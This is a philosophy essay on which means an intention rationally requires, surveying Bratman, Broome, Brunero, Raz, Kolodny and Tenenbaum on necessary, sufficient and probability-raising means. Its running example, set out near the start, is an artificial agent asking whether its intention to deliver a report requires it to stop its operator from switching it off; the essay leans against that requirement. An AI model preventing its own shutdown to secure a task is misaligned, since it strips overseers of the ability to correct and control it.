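# Necessary means and means that only raise the chance of success: what an intention requires of an agent

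## Intentions, means and chances: the ideas needed

Instrumental rationality is the part of practical rationality that concerns taking suitable means to one's ends. In an example from Jonathan Way's *Instrumental Rationality*, a person who decides to give up smoking would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and to spend less time around smokers, and irrational to do nothing. But some people quit while their friends continue to smoke, so avoiding smokers helps but isn't necessary, and it isn't obvious that an intention to quit requires taking every means of that sort.

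Now suppose an operator has asked an artificial agent for a report. The agent intends to deliver it by noon and has the material and the time to do so. The only thing that might stop it is the operator switching it off before noon for the operator's own reasons, and the agent puts the probability of that at 0.05. The agent knows it could perform some act that would keep it running until the report is delivered. Does its intention to deliver the report require it to perform that act?

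To decide whether the agent's intention requires the act, we need to be clear about what an intention is and what sort of means the act would be. The act may seem to be required because it serves the agent's end, but the report will very probably arrive without it.

### What an intention is

On one long-standing view, an intention consists of desires and beliefs. To intend to fly home on Sunday is to want to do so and to have suitable beliefs about doing it. Michael Bratman rejects this view in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984). He argues that people are planning creatures who often settle in advance what they will do, and that they sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options they find equally attractive. In such a case, nothing in the person's desires and beliefs favoured the chosen option, but after choosing it they have a plan that guides what they do next.

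In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons for settling things in advance. First, deliberation takes time and effort, and an agent that left every choice to the last moment would have little of either available. Second, agents need to coordinate, both with one another and with their own later activities. His example is an intention to fly back to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. The intention leaves open how he will get from his hotel to the airport, so he has to work that out before the evening. He could take the afternoon limo, but he already plans to meet an old friend then, so he rules it out without weighing its merits. He then chooses between the cab and the bus by weighing speed and convenience against cost. If he settles on a cab at six, he will normally at least try to take one when he sees that it is six.

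An intention controls what an agent does when the time comes, and until then the agent has to find means of carrying it out. Agents also don't readily reconsider an intention once they have formed it. Someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than expected, may reasonably go in without reconsidering, even if they would have chosen the concert had they thought again. Reconsidering takes time and effort. But some discoveries require it, such as coming to believe that one cannot do what one intended.

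These are descriptions of roles. In the same paper, Bratman briefly discusses the design of artificial planners with limited resources. The report's case assumes only that some state of the agent plays these roles.

Philosophers often say that an intention settles a question. Alonso (2017), in *Intending, Settling, and Relying*, distinguishes two things this can mean. My intention to attend a conference settles in my mind what I will do this weekend, so I book a room and turn down other invitations. It also tends to settle the matter in fact, because it leads me to go, though it may fail. Mere goals do neither. Alonso takes from David Velleman the example of a person who has the goal of winning a research fellowship. She may work hard for it, but she knows that whether she gets it isn't up to her, so she can hardly regard the question as settled.

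A preference differs from an intention in much the same way. Bratman could rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish his paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) quotes Bratman's description of intentions as "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes" (a pro-attitude is any attitude in favour of something), and explains that even a predominant desire is not enough for an intention, since it need not involve a commitment to act.

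If the agent with the report merely preferred that the report arrive by noon, it would presumably also prefer a 0.99 chance of that to a 0.95 chance, other things equal, and the preference would have no natural stopping point. An intention instead poses a problem, "how am I to do this?", which can have a good enough answer. Once Bratman has settled on the cab, his intention to fly doesn't by itself require him to make his arrival at the airport as close to certain as he can. This is a suggestion about where the argument might go, not a proof. Someone could reply that an agent who passes up an easy improvement isn't really committed.

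An agent can expect something, even something its plan will certainly involve, without intending it. For example, a marathon runner who expects to wear down her sneakers normally doesn't intend to wear them down. Bratman's evidence is that she isn't disposed to look for ways of doing it, whereas if she intends to reach the track by nine, she will look for a way to get there. Similarly, the agent with the report presumably expects to be running at noon, but it doesn't follow from that alone that it intends to be.

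### Necessary, sufficient and probability-raising means

In ordinary speech a means is a tool or a cause, but philosophers use the word more widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts flicking a switch as a means to lighting a room, but also playing one measure of a sonata as a means to playing the whole, and registering for a conference as a means to attending it. It also includes acts that prevent possible obstacles to the end, such as getting vaccinated against a disease that could keep someone from completing the school year. An act can be a means even if it has only some chance of helping.

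The vaccination example is the one most similar to our agent's option of preventing the shutdown. A vaccine doesn't teach pupils arithmetic, and many would get through the year without it, but it removes a possible obstacle. Preventing the shutdown likewise adds nothing to the report but removes a possible obstacle to delivering it. It therefore counts as a means to delivering the report, but we still need to determine what kind of means it is.

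An action is a necessary means to an end if the agent can do it and the end will not come about unless they do. If a conference admits only people who have registered, registering is a necessary means to attending.

A sufficient means is an action, or a set of actions, that will achieve the end given what the agent takes for granted. For someone who has to get to Alaska, flying there is sufficient, and so is going by sea. Neither is necessary, because the other would do. Flying gets the traveller to Alaska only if the plane doesn't turn back, but it is still a sufficient means for a traveller who takes for granted that it won't, as travellers usually do.

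A probability-raising means makes the end more likely than it would otherwise be. Elson (2019) gives the example of Rhys, who wants to win a bike in a raffle and can improve his chances by buying more tickets. Buying a first ticket is necessary, since nobody wins a raffle without one. Each further ticket only raises his chance, since he could win without it and might still lose after buying it.

As the raffle shows, one act can fall under more than one of these descriptions, and most necessary and sufficient means also raise the probability of the end. But how much an act raises that probability is a poor guide to whether the agent could do without it. Consider Professor Procrastinate, a character invented by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter and discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He ought to review a certain book, and accepting the commission is a necessary means to reviewing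 it, but he is very unlikely to write the review even if he accepts. Accepting is equally necessary for his counterpart, Professor Dispatch, who very probably will write the review once he has accepted.

*Ends to Means* (Bedke 2017) gives a contrasting case, in which a means greatly raises the chance of success but isn't necessary. A rogue state has launched a nuclear warhead, and a defence system has already fired one interceptor with a 0.5 probability of stopping it. You can fire another, which has an even chance of hitting if the first misses. The warhead then gets through only if both miss, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so your shot raises the chance of stopping it from 0.5 to 0.75. Firing is an excellent thing to do, but it isn't a necessary means, because the first interceptor may stop the warhead alone, and it isn't sufficient either. If Procrastinate has one chance in ten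 of finishing his review once he accepts, then accepting, which is necessary, raises his chance of success by 0.1, less than the 0.25 gained by firing the unnecessary second interceptor.

Bedke thinks cases like this support a theory on which being a means to an end consists only in raising the end's probability. Roughly, an action is a means if it makes the end more probable than the worst alternative open to the agent would, and how much reason there is to take it depends on the size of the increase. On this theory, it is hard to see how a necessary means could be special, except in how much it raises the probability. But the theory is about how much reason there is to take a means, and it leaves open whether an agent who passes one up is irrational.

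At first sight, the agent with the report seems to be in the same position as someone who could fire a second interceptor, except that acting would raise the chance of success by much less. If only a shutdown can stop the report, its chance of arriving by noon is 0.95 without the preventive act and close to 1 with it.

### Reasons, requirements and confidence

A reason counts in favour of an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. Suppose that our traveller ought to take a job in Alaska, and that the flight costs more than the job pays, while a merchant ship offers free passage. She may have some reason to fly, but flying would be silly, and she would not be irrational if she stayed off the plane. A requirement of rationality is different, because anyone who breaches it is irrational. The most important one for means and ends is, roughly, not to intend an end while failing to intend a step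 that one believes necessary for it. An agent can meet this requirement by intending the step or by giving up the end.

What an agent has reason to do can differ completely from what coherence requires of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who intends to drink a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of her holds gin, but it holds petrol. If reasons depend on the facts, she has no reason to mix the stuff with tonic. Her attitudes are still coherent if she intends to mix it. They would be incoherent if she went on intending to have the drink, believed this bottle was her only way to get it, and refused to pour. Rhys, by contrast, has a reason to buy a sixth raffle ticket, but it would not be irrational for him to stop at five.

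If our agent has only a reason to prevent the shutdown, other considerations can outweigh that reason, such as the operator's interest in being able to switch it off. The agent can then leave the switch alone and carry on with the report. If it is under a requirement, it would be irrational unless it either prevented the shutdown or stopped intending to deliver the report.

What an agent must do about its means also depends on its beliefs, which come in two forms. All-out belief is taking something to be so. Credence is a degree of confidence, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. A person can believe that the shop shuts at six, and plan her afternoon around it, without being certain of it. Similarly, our agent can have a credence of 0.05 that the operator will switch it off and still have the all-out belief that it will deliver the report.

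Philosophers disagree about whether it needs that belief in order to intend delivery. Gilbert Harman and Velleman hold that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Paul Grice supported such a view by pointing out that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not." Bratman disagrees, and offers himself as a counterexample. He plans to stop at the bookstore on his way home, but he knows that once he is on his bike he tends to go into "automatic pilot" and may well forget. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't, yet he still seems to intend to stop.

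Bratman shows that a compromise requiring only a credence above one half fails, because intentions have to combine into larger plans and the probability of doing several things together can fall below one half even when the probability of each is above it. If an agent is 0.7 confident of doing one thing and 0.7 confident of doing another, and the two are independent, its confidence of doing both is 0.49. Under the compromise, it could rationally intend each but not the pair. Our agent would eventually face the same problem. With a 0.95 chance on each of fourteen independent days, its chance of delivering all fourteen reports is a little under one half. The dispute matters less on a single morning. Unless belief requires more confidence than 0.95, the agent can believe that it will deliver the report, and then neither side has grounds for denying that it intends to.

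Expected utility theory is well developed and works with credences throughout. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. On this theory, an agent should choose an act with the highest expected utility. Any increase in the chance of a valued outcome therefore counts in an act's favour, however small the increase and however good the chances already were.

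The question is which means an intention requires of an agent, and which it only gives the agent some ground for taking. Way is confident that instrumental rationality requires us to take any necessary means to our ends, and so some sufficient means. He is equally clear that it doesn't require us to take all the means there are, since there are many ways of getting from London to Paris and nobody has to use every one. Beyond this, he says, the matter is less clear. Many cases fall in that unclear region if Millgram, reviewing Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, is right that cases with exactly one way of getting something done are artificial and quite rare. Even "gives some ground" may be too strong, because many philosophers deny that intentions provide reasons at all, and would trace any reason for the means back to whatever made the end worth pursuing.

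## The requirement to intend necessary means

Most philosophers agree that something is wrong with a person who intends an end but won't intend a step she believes is necessary for it. It is harder to say exactly which requirement she violates. "Intend the means to your ends" is too strong, because people have many ends whose means they don't intend, and few of them are irrational for that reason. Philosophers have improved this requirement by adding qualifications, each of which deals with a counterexample.

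### Building up the requirement

A traveller who intends to reach Alaska and refuses to fly is coherent if she intends to go by sea, so the requirement must concern necessary means. It must also concern what the agent believes to be necessary. Broome (2005) points out in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* that a person can intend an end, fail to take the means to it and still be entirely rational, since she may have neither the belief nor any evidence that it is the means.

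Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, describes someone at a fair who intends to ride the rollercoaster and believes that they have to stand in line to ride it, but doesn't intend to stand in line. This person is plainly irrational, and would be even if they ought not to be at the fair at all.

It is still too strong to say that an agent is irrational whenever it intends an end, believes that some means is necessary for it, and doesn't intend that means. Suppose your dentist intends to remove your tooth and believes that she can't do so without causing you pain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she needn't intend to cause you pain, because she may believe that she will remove the tooth whether or not she intends the pain. But she presumably believes that she will remove it only if she intends to use her instruments, so she would be irrational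 if she didn't intend to use them. Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, has a similar case in which a teacher intends to grade fairly and believes that he will do so only if he hurts some students' feelings. He isn't required to intend to hurt their feelings. But if he believes that he will grade fairly only if he intends to hide the names on the papers, he is required to intend that or to give up either this belief or his intention to grade fairly.

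The requirement to intend necessary means applies only if the agent believes that the means won't come about unless it intends them. An example of Broome's suggests that this qualification is needed even if we count pain and hurt feelings as side effects, not means, and set side effects aside. The Queen intends to catch a plane at ten in the morning, and she believes that she will catch it only if she is awake at six. Being awake isn't a mere side effect of catching the plane, since she can't get ready while asleep. But she intends to get up at five to feed the corgis, so she believes that she will be awake at six anyway. She can therefore be perfectly rational without intending to be awake at six. Similarly, the agent with the report must still be running when it delivers the report, but if it believes that it will be running anyway, the requirement doesn't oblige it to intend to be.

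The last qualification concerns time. A beginning student intends to earn a doctorate and believes that, once her dissertation is finished, she will have to intend to file the final paperwork. She doesn't yet intend to file it, because she trusts that she will when the time comes, and it isn't clear that she is incoherent. Joseph Raz's *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005) gives several cases of this kind. In one, he decided two weeks ago to visit a friend in Covent Garden this evening. The visit is two hours off and the journey takes an hour at most, so he hasn't yet formed any intention about whether to go by underground, bus or taxi or on foot. Someone might also intend to retire to the seaside in twenty years and give up the idea after ten, without ever having intended any means to it or having been irrational.

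With this qualification, an agent breaches the necessary-means requirement if, at the same time, it intends an end, believes that it will achieve the end only if it intends a certain means at that time, and doesn't intend that means. The requirement applies much less often than the slogan, and Raz thinks that opportunities to breach it may be very rare. An agent can hold this belief without being certain of it, and a later section discusses the problems this causes.

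### Three versions compared

Bratman's version applies to plans as a whole. An agent may leave a plan partial, but as time passes it must fill in means and preliminary steps, at least to the extent it believes is now required to carry out the plan. Bratman calls this demand means-end coherence. Most other writers use that name only for the narrower requirement to intend necessary means. Someone who hasn't chosen between the cab and the bus by the last moment for leaving has violated Bratman's demand, although neither vehicle is necessary. The next section discusses such failures.

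Broome and Brunero both offer formulas for the narrower requirement. Let I(x) mean that the agent intends x, let B(x) mean that the agent believes x, and read "x → y" as "x only if y". Rationality then requires the following to hold of the agent:

In Broome's formulation, if an agent intends e, believes that e will happen only if m does, and believes that m will happen only if the agent intends m, then the agent intends m. In Brunero's, if an agent intends e and believes that e will happen only if the agent intends m, then the agent intends m.

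In Broome's formula, e and m stand for propositions, and the agent has all the attitudes at the same time. If e is "the Queen catches the plane at ten" and m is "the Queen is awake at six", the formula doesn't require her to intend m, because she doesn't believe that m will be true only if she intends it, which the formula writes as B(m → I(m)). Broome drops the word "means" from the formula. He says that the clause about intending makes it unnecessary, and that the formula is a little more general without it.

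Brunero's formula does not specify times, and he says it needs refining, partly to allow for people who trust their future selves. He gives the example of someone who intends to buy a house next year and trusts that he will intend to fill in the legal paperwork when it is due.

Broome's formula also has two beliefs where Brunero's has one, and an agent can have Brunero's belief without Broome's. In a puzzle that Way takes from Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who intends to drink an unpleasant toxin. The prize is for the intention, so you can win without drinking. Suppose you intend to win but don't intend to drink. You breach Brunero's formula, because you believe that you will win only if you intend to drink, but you don't breach Broome's, because you don't believe that you will win only if you drink. Broome's result seems better because, as Way remarks, a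 person who can't bring herself to intend to drink seems unfortunate rather than irrational. The two formulas agree in ordinary cases, where the intention matters only because it leads to the act.

### Wide scope and the symmetry objection

Both formulas are wide-scope, meaning that rationality requires the whole "if … then" statement to be true of the agent. In a narrow-scope version, if an agent intends the end and has the relevant belief, rationality requires it to intend the means.

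The difference between the two versions matters when the end is bad. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. The narrow-scope version requires him to intend to kill his rival. If people also ought to do whatever rationality requires, then he ought to intend the murder merely because he has adopted an end. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Broome thinks it isn't credible, because an end may be "pointless, stupid or harmful" and adopting it can't create a reason to pursue it. The wide-scope version only requires the ruler not to have that intention and belief without intending the murder, so he can comply by giving up the intention to stay in power.

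One might object that the ruler must still intend to kill, because he does intend to stay in power and does have the belief. Broome replies that this kind of inference is a fallacy elsewhere. Necessarily, if Mary is a widow, she has been married, but it doesn't follow from her being a widow that it was necessary for her to marry. Similarly, a person may have reason to [intend the means if she intends the end], and may intend the end, without having reason to intend the means.

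Defenders of narrow scope could weaken their claim and say that the agent has only *a* reason to intend the means. Way finds this more plausible but too weak, since it doesn't explain why the person who won't stand in line is irrational.

An agent who violates the wide-scope requirement can come to comply with it in three ways. Brunero's example is a traveller who intends to get to New York this afternoon and believes that he will get there only if he intends to buy an aeroplane ticket, but doesn't intend to buy one. He can form the intention to buy a ticket, give up the trip, or stop believing that he needs to intend to buy one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes an objection from several critics, including Mark Schroeder and Niko Kolodny. If the requirement is wide-scope, all three changes satisfy it equally well, but they don't seem equally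 rational. It is odd for the traveller to drop that belief just because he doesn't intend to buy a ticket. And giving up the trip seems more like escaping from the requirement than complying with it.

The point about belief has a fairly good answer. Beliefs are subject to requirements of their own, and someone who drops a well-supported belief to make his attitudes fit together breaches one of those, even though he complies with the necessary-means requirement. Way's formulation removes this way of complying. On his version, if you believe that a means is necessary, you are rationally required to [intend the means if you intend the end]. If you lose the belief, the requirement no longer applies to you, so you haven't complied with it.

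The point about giving up the end is harder to settle. A person who gives up a trip after learning the price of the ticket has done nothing irrational, and Brunero argues that a requirement simply to intend the means would wrongly make her irrational. A defender of narrow scope can answer that the requirement no longer applies once she gives up the trip. But then the two sides agree about who is irrational at any moment, namely an agent that intends the end, believes the means is necessary and doesn't intend the means. They disagree about whether giving up the end counts as complying with the requirement, and about whether such an agent must intend the means. Neither dispute affects which means the requirement covers.

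### Why it might stop at necessary means

An agent that leaves out a helpful means also lowers its chance of success. We therefore need to explain why leaving out a necessary means is irrational when leaving out a helpful one isn't.

One explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to a later book of Brunero's, is that the incoherent agent's intention can't be carried out if his belief is true. The traveller believes he won't reach New York unless he intends to buy a ticket, and he doesn't intend to buy one. If he is right, he won't reach New York. This doesn't apply to a means that is merely helpful. You can decline to fire the second interceptor, be right that it would have improved the odds, and still stop the warhead with the first.

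This neatly explains why the requirement would cover only necessary means. It is less clear why ruling out success should matter so much more than making it very unlikely. An agent that lets its chance of success fall from 0.99 to 0.01 hasn't ruled success out, but it doesn't seem to manage its affairs much better than one that has.

Bratman's explanation is practical, and Brunero quotes his suggestion that intentions "aim at the coordinated control of action that achieves what is intended". If an agent leaves out a step that it believes it must now intend, then given its beliefs, the plan can't work and the intention can't achieve that aim. Bratman has also argued that we have a reason to be coherent in this way because coherence is part of governing ourselves.

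The practical explanation would extend to helpful means to some extent. An agent that never bothered with them would achieve less of what it intended, so there is a case for being generally disposed to look for them. This fits Brunero's account of how an intention guides planning. If he intends to write a paper and thinks that a library book by Parfit would help, he will plan to check it out, and he will leave a book by Williams on the shelf if he thinks it would be of no use. He doesn't say that he needs Parfit's book to write the paper.

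But an argument for having a disposition doesn't establish a requirement that applies every time. A plan without the Parfit book can still produce the paper. Bratman's reasons for having plans also favour limiting them, because an agent with limited time would never finish planning if it had to add every step that improved its chances. I think this shows that, on practical grounds, an intention doesn't require every helpful means. The practical explanation leaves open whether an agent may pass up a large improvement that requires no sacrifice.

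Cognitivists explain the requirement differently. They trace what is wrong with the incoherent agent to its beliefs. One version builds on Harman and Velleman's view, which Kieran Setiya shares, that intending involves believing one will succeed. On that view the traveller believes:

1. I will travel to New York this afternoon.
2. I will travel to New York this afternoon only if I intend to buy a ticket.

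It follows that he intends to buy a ticket. Rationality requires people to believe what follows from their beliefs or to give up one of those beliefs, so he must either believe that he intends to buy one or drop (1) or (2). If he drops (1), he no longer intends to travel, and if he drops (2), he no longer thinks the means is necessary. This argument leaves a gap, because he could believe that he intends to buy a ticket and be mistaken. Setiya tries to close it by arguing that this sort of false belief about one's own intentions is itself irrational.

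The derivation fails for means that only make success more likely. Suppose the agent believes that it will deliver the report and that a certain act would make delivery more likely. These beliefs imply nothing about whether it intends the act. The requirement covers only necessary means because believing that it will succeed commits the agent only to what success implies.

In one kind of case, cognitivism's requirement also covers means that aren't necessary. Suppose that believing something requires a confidence of at least 0.9, and that a runner's chance of finishing a marathon is 0.95 if she trains and 0.5 if she doesn't. Training isn't necessary, but if she knows she won't train, she can't reasonably believe that she will finish, and on this version of cognitivism she can't reasonably intend to finish either. She must train or give up the end, just as if training were necessary. The agent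 with the report isn't in her position unless belief requires more confidence than 0.95.

Jay Wallace's cognitivism starts from the weaker claim that a person who intends to do something believes it *possible* that he will do it. On this view, the traveller believes that he can get to New York, that he can get there only if he intends to buy a ticket, and that he doesn't intend to buy one. Wallace argues that these beliefs are inconsistent. Brunero doubts it, because the traveller thinks only that getting to New York *without* intending to buy a ticket is impossible. Similarly, Hank can't go to Nashville without going to Tennessee, but even if he isn't going to Tennessee, he may still be able to go to Nashville. Brunero repairs the view by saying that someone who intends an end doesn't believe that he *certainly won't* achieve it. If the traveller believes that he certainly won't get to New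 York unless he intends to buy a ticket, and believes that he doesn't intend to, then he is committed to believing that he certainly won't get there. The marathon case doesn't arise for either version, but neither extends to merely helpful means, since an agent that leaves one out can still believe that success is possible and has no reason to think failure certain.

Cognitivism therefore gives a clear reason for stopping at necessity, or close to it, but it may not be the right explanation. A man might intend to lift a heavy log off his porch without having any belief about whether he will succeed. If he thinks he must bend his knees to lift it but doesn't intend to bend them, he is incoherent, even though he lacks the belief in success that Harman's version relies on. Harman suggests that such a man intends only to *try* to lift the log. Brunero answers that bending one's knees isn't necessary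 for trying, so on Harman's suggestion the man would be coherent.

Velleman imagines that he intends to fly to Chicago but knows that he often forgets trips he has planned. He asks why, if he doesn't believe that he will go, he should be required to buy a ticket rather than weigh its expected benefits against those of other investments. Brunero replies that he isn't required to buy it, since he can give up the trip. But he can't rationally keep the intention to go and believe that going depends on intending to buy a ticket, yet not intend to buy one. This seems right to me, and it means that doubts about success don't by themselves turn a necessary means into a merely helpful one.

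Another objection applies even to Brunero's repaired version, which he regards as the best available. A person who discovers a fault in his beliefs should correct it by following the evidence. The traveller has strong evidence from introspection that he doesn't intend to buy a ticket. If he still believes he needs one, the evidence leads to the conclusion that he certainly won't get to New York, so the only rational response would be to give up the trip. But forming the intention to buy a ticket is obviously also a rational response, and rules about evidence don't explain why it is.

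I find Brunero's explanation, which appeals to ruling out success, the most promising of these accounts of where the requirement stops. It doesn't require the agent to believe he will succeed, and it applies to both the man with the log and the traveller. Bratman's explanation better shows why agents should care about the requirement, but it is less precise about where the requirement stops.

### Is there really such a requirement?

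Raz denies that there is any principle of rationality specifically about means and ends. On his view, a person who has good enough reason to do something has reason to carry out any one of the plans that would facilitate it, whether or not that plan is necessary. Raz thinks that when someone is irrational in failing to intend a means, his general capacity to respond to reasons has malfunctioned. The same fault can make someone dither about how to pursue his ends or about which ends to adopt.

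Raz also argues that people are often rational when they don't intend a means they believe necessary. Besides the cases of delay, he describes a smoker who has tried to quit by cutting down and failed. The smoker now believes that the only way is to stop altogether, but he is still smoking because he is working up the nerve to adopt that plan. Raz doesn't think the smoker is irrational yet.

These cases count against Broome's informal statement, that a person is irrational if she doesn't intend whatever she believes is a necessary means to her end, but not against his formula. The smoker believes that he has to stop altogether, but he doesn't believe that he will stop only if he intends to *now*. If he came to believe that today was his last chance, and still intended to quit without intending to stop, he would seem incoherent. Dithering also doesn't explain every case. The traveller may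 firmly intend to go to New York and firmly refuse to buy a ticket. Each attitude might be reasonable alone, but his mistake is having both while believing that he needs the ticket.

Kolodny is sceptical that we ought to comply with the requirement. As Way reports his argument, if we ought to comply, there must be some reason to do so every time. The reason can't always be that complying helps us achieve other things we ought to achieve, because sometimes it doesn't, as when someone forms an intention to take the means to an end he ought not to have. Being *disposed* to comply might do us good over the long run, but a reason to have a disposition isn't a reason to act on it every time. Nor can the reason be that complying is part of what it is to intend something, since people seem to have intentions and still breach the requirement. Kolodny also finds it "outlandish" to treat psychic tidiness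 as a final end alongside pleasure, friendship and knowledge.

Kolodny proposes to explain the appearance of a requirement in other ways. One is that whenever a person is incoherent in this way, she has at least one attitude, or some pattern of attitudes, that she ought not to have anyway. This works for a madman who intends to start a world war but doesn't intend to launch the missile, since he ought not to intend the war. It works less well for harmless choices. Suppose I ought to take a can of beans, and the shelf holds two equally good cans. I intend to take the left one and believe I will get it only if I intend to reach left, but I don't intend to reach left. I am incoherent, even though I was free to intend to take the left can or not. Kolodny can appeal to what I ought to intend overall rather than to each intention separately, but the argument for that version relies on contestable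 assumptions, including that I ought to know what I don't intend.

Another of his proposals is that the incoherent person fails to follow her own judgment about what she has reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample in which a woman intends to kill her boss but knows that she ought to give up the intention. Instead, she forms an intention to poison the office coffee, which she believes is a necessary means. She has gone against her own judgment and done something terrible, but her attitudes now fit together in one respect that they didn't before. If that is right, there is a requirement here that isn't about following one's own judgment.

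Way answers Kolodny with the obvious reason why you should either intend to stand in line or stop intending to ride, which is that standing in line is necessary for riding. He thinks this fact counts against intending to ride while not intending to stand in line. If you falsely believe that standing in line is necessary, you still have what would be a reason if your belief were true, and Way explains your irrationality as a failure to respond to it. A sceptic may feel that this restates the requirement instead of justifying it. But Way's account avoids treating tidiness as valuable in itself, and the reason it gives is of the right sort, since people can decide what to do in the light of it.

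Broome accepts that the requirement exists but leaves open whether there is always a reason to comply with it. He compares requirements of rationality with those of law, grammar and convention. Someone who offers his left hand to shake has breached a convention, whether or not he had any reason to follow it. This position has some advantage when an agent can't give up an end. Suppose a man can't stop intending to smoke and believes that he will smoke only if he intends to buy cigarettes. If he ought to be coherent, and ought to take any necessary means to what he ought to do, it seems to follow that he ought to intend to buy cigarettes. Bratman avoids this conclusion by saying that the requirement remains but the reason to be coherent lapses when a person has lost the ability to govern himself in the matter, whereas Broome needn't say that there was ever such a reason.

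If Raz is right, necessary means lose their special standing, and merely helpful means don't gain it. He holds that people have reasons to take helpful steps towards worthwhile ends, but that having such a reason doesn't by itself make it irrational not to intend the step. For example, he has good enough reason to spend next spring on a Greek island, in the American Southwest, or at home catching up on his writing. He could sensibly take an option on a cottage on the island now, while it is cheap, but he isn't irrational if he doesn't.

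## The requirement to settle on some sufficient means

If Bratman is still standing in his hotel lobby at the last moment he can leave, and hasn't chosen between the cab and the bus, he is about to miss his flight. Yet he may intend every means he believes necessary. He may even intend to take one or the other, which really is necessary.

### Filling in a plan in time

Bratman's broader demand covers this failure, because it requires an agent to fill in a plan as far as the agent believes is now required. A plan that includes the cab can be complete enough without the bus. Because the demand covers only what is required now, the agent can also wait. On Friday, Bratman can intend to fly on Sunday with no idea how he will get to the airport, as long as he believes he can still work that out later.

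One can write a demand of this kind in the notation of Brunero's formula. Let m₁, m₂ and so on be the different ways of reaching the end e. Rationality then requires the following of an agent at any one time:

If I(e), and B(e → [I(m₁) or I(m₂) or …]), then I(m₁) or I(m₂) or ….

In words, if an agent intends an end, and believes that it will achieve that end only if it now intends one of the ways of reaching it, then it intends at least one of them. On Friday Bratman doesn't have that belief, so he complies. In the lobby he does, and a vague intention to take the cab or the bus is no longer enough, because the formula requires an intention to take the cab or an intention to take the bus. Like the necessary-means requirement, this one is wide-scope, so he could also comply by giving up the flight.

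A rule requiring people to intend every means they believe sufficient would be mistaken. Brunero (2023), in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, gives the example of a donor who knows she can give money to a charity by mailing a cheque or by putting an envelope of cash in the donation box. She intends to mail the cheque and doesn't intend to leave any cash. This isn't irrational, but it would break the rule, which would require her to donate both ways.

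An agent who is still waiting to settle on a course may already need to act. Paul (2023), in *Rational powers and inaction*, describes people who intend to take a PhD if a good programme admits them with full funding, and otherwise to go to law school or go backpacking in Europe. They haven't settled on one course and don't need to yet, but they would be irrational if they did nothing to keep those courses open, for instance if they let every application deadline pass.

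Sometimes circumstances set a clear deadline for settling on a means. Brunero imagines that he intends to swim in a race tomorrow, knows he must register online, and sees that registration is about to close. He would allow a short grace period in such cases, since nobody can update their attitudes instantly, but he doubts anyone could say exactly how long it should be.

Other cases have no sharp deadline. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, describes baking a cake and stopping halfway to listen to the radio. One more millisecond of listening never makes the difference between an acceptable cake and no cake, and at every moment he may prefer to go on listening. But if he always does what he prefers, the whipped eggs turn to mush. Tenenbaum concludes that he must go back to baking at some point, although there is no particular moment at which he must do so. He could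 therefore be rational at each moment but irrational over the whole afternoon.

This is a problem for any demand that depends on what the agent believes it must do *now*. The baker never believes that he has to return to his eggs this very millisecond, so he never violates the formula above, even if he never bakes the cake. The formula works better for the closing registration window than for the radio. For cases like the baker's, we need to add that an agent must take its means soon enough, and judge whether it has done so over the whole period. Tenenbaum compares this to skydiving. The guide will give a nervous customer some time at the open door, but not unlimited time, and no theory of rationality could pick out the instant when she must bend her legs.

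People who know they tend to put things off may need to settle more than this. Suppose someone wants to read *War and Peace* on a beach holiday and expects to choose a swim over the book every time. On Tenenbaum's view, he isn't taking sufficient means until he adopts a stricter policy, such as reading ten pages before breakfast every day.

### Tenenbaum's principle

Tenenbaum set out his theory in the book *Rational Powers in Action* (2020). It starts from actions where Bratman starts from intentions. An agent comes under instrumental demands because it is pursuing an end, such as baking a cake. His main principle is a pattern of reasoning:

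1. The agent is pursuing A.
2. Pursuing B₁, B₂, … and Bₙ together is sufficient for pursuing A.
3. So the agent pursues each of B₁ to Bₙ, while also pursuing the others.

The last clause is needed because part of a sufficient means may be useless on its own. For example, making cake batter is pointless if one isn't going to bake it. Tenenbaum has a companion principle for means that only contribute to an end.

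Tenenbaum concludes from this theory that a person is instrumentally irrational if she knowingly fails to pursue any sufficient means to an end that she is pursuing. The donor is therefore rational even though she isn't leaving cash in the box, which is a sufficient means, because she is pursuing another one.

It isn't obvious that the principle applies to an agent who has only formed an intention. Brunero's swimmer may have decided to race tomorrow but not yet packed his bag or looked up directions. If he also refuses to register, he seems irrational, but he doesn't yet seem to be pursuing anything. Tenenbaum can reply that actions often have gaps, like the time the baker spends listening to the radio, and that forming an intention may simply begin an action with a gap at the start. Brunero objects that a gap at the start needs some action after it. If the swimmer never takes a step towards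 the race, there is no action for the gap to belong to.

Tenenbaum (2023), in *Rational Powers in Interaction*, answers that the swimmer has already begun if he has even turned down a party because of the race. If the swimmer has done nothing, Tenenbaum isn't confident that the fault is practical. It might lie in the swimmer's beliefs, as cognitivists hold. Brunero suggests that Tenenbaum could easily fix his principle by counting intentions for the future as well as actions, which would make it a version of the sufficient-means requirement. The dispute makes no difference to the agent with the report, since it has already started work.

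### Two Pattys

Brunero tests the principle on Principled Patty, the new chair of a philosophy department, who wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. She knows she could get it by blackmailing the dean, but she refuses because this is against her moral principles. Instead, she lobbies the dean's advisory committee, works on a detailed request and tries to persuade other departments that the university needs a logician. She isn't sure that any of this will work.

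Patty knows of only one sufficient means, blackmailing the dean, and isn't pursuing it, so Tenenbaum's principle implies that she is irrational. But she doesn't seem irrational, because she thinks lobbying might get her the hire. She would be irrational if she believed that blackmail was the only way to get the hire, yet neither blackmailed the dean nor gave up on the hire.

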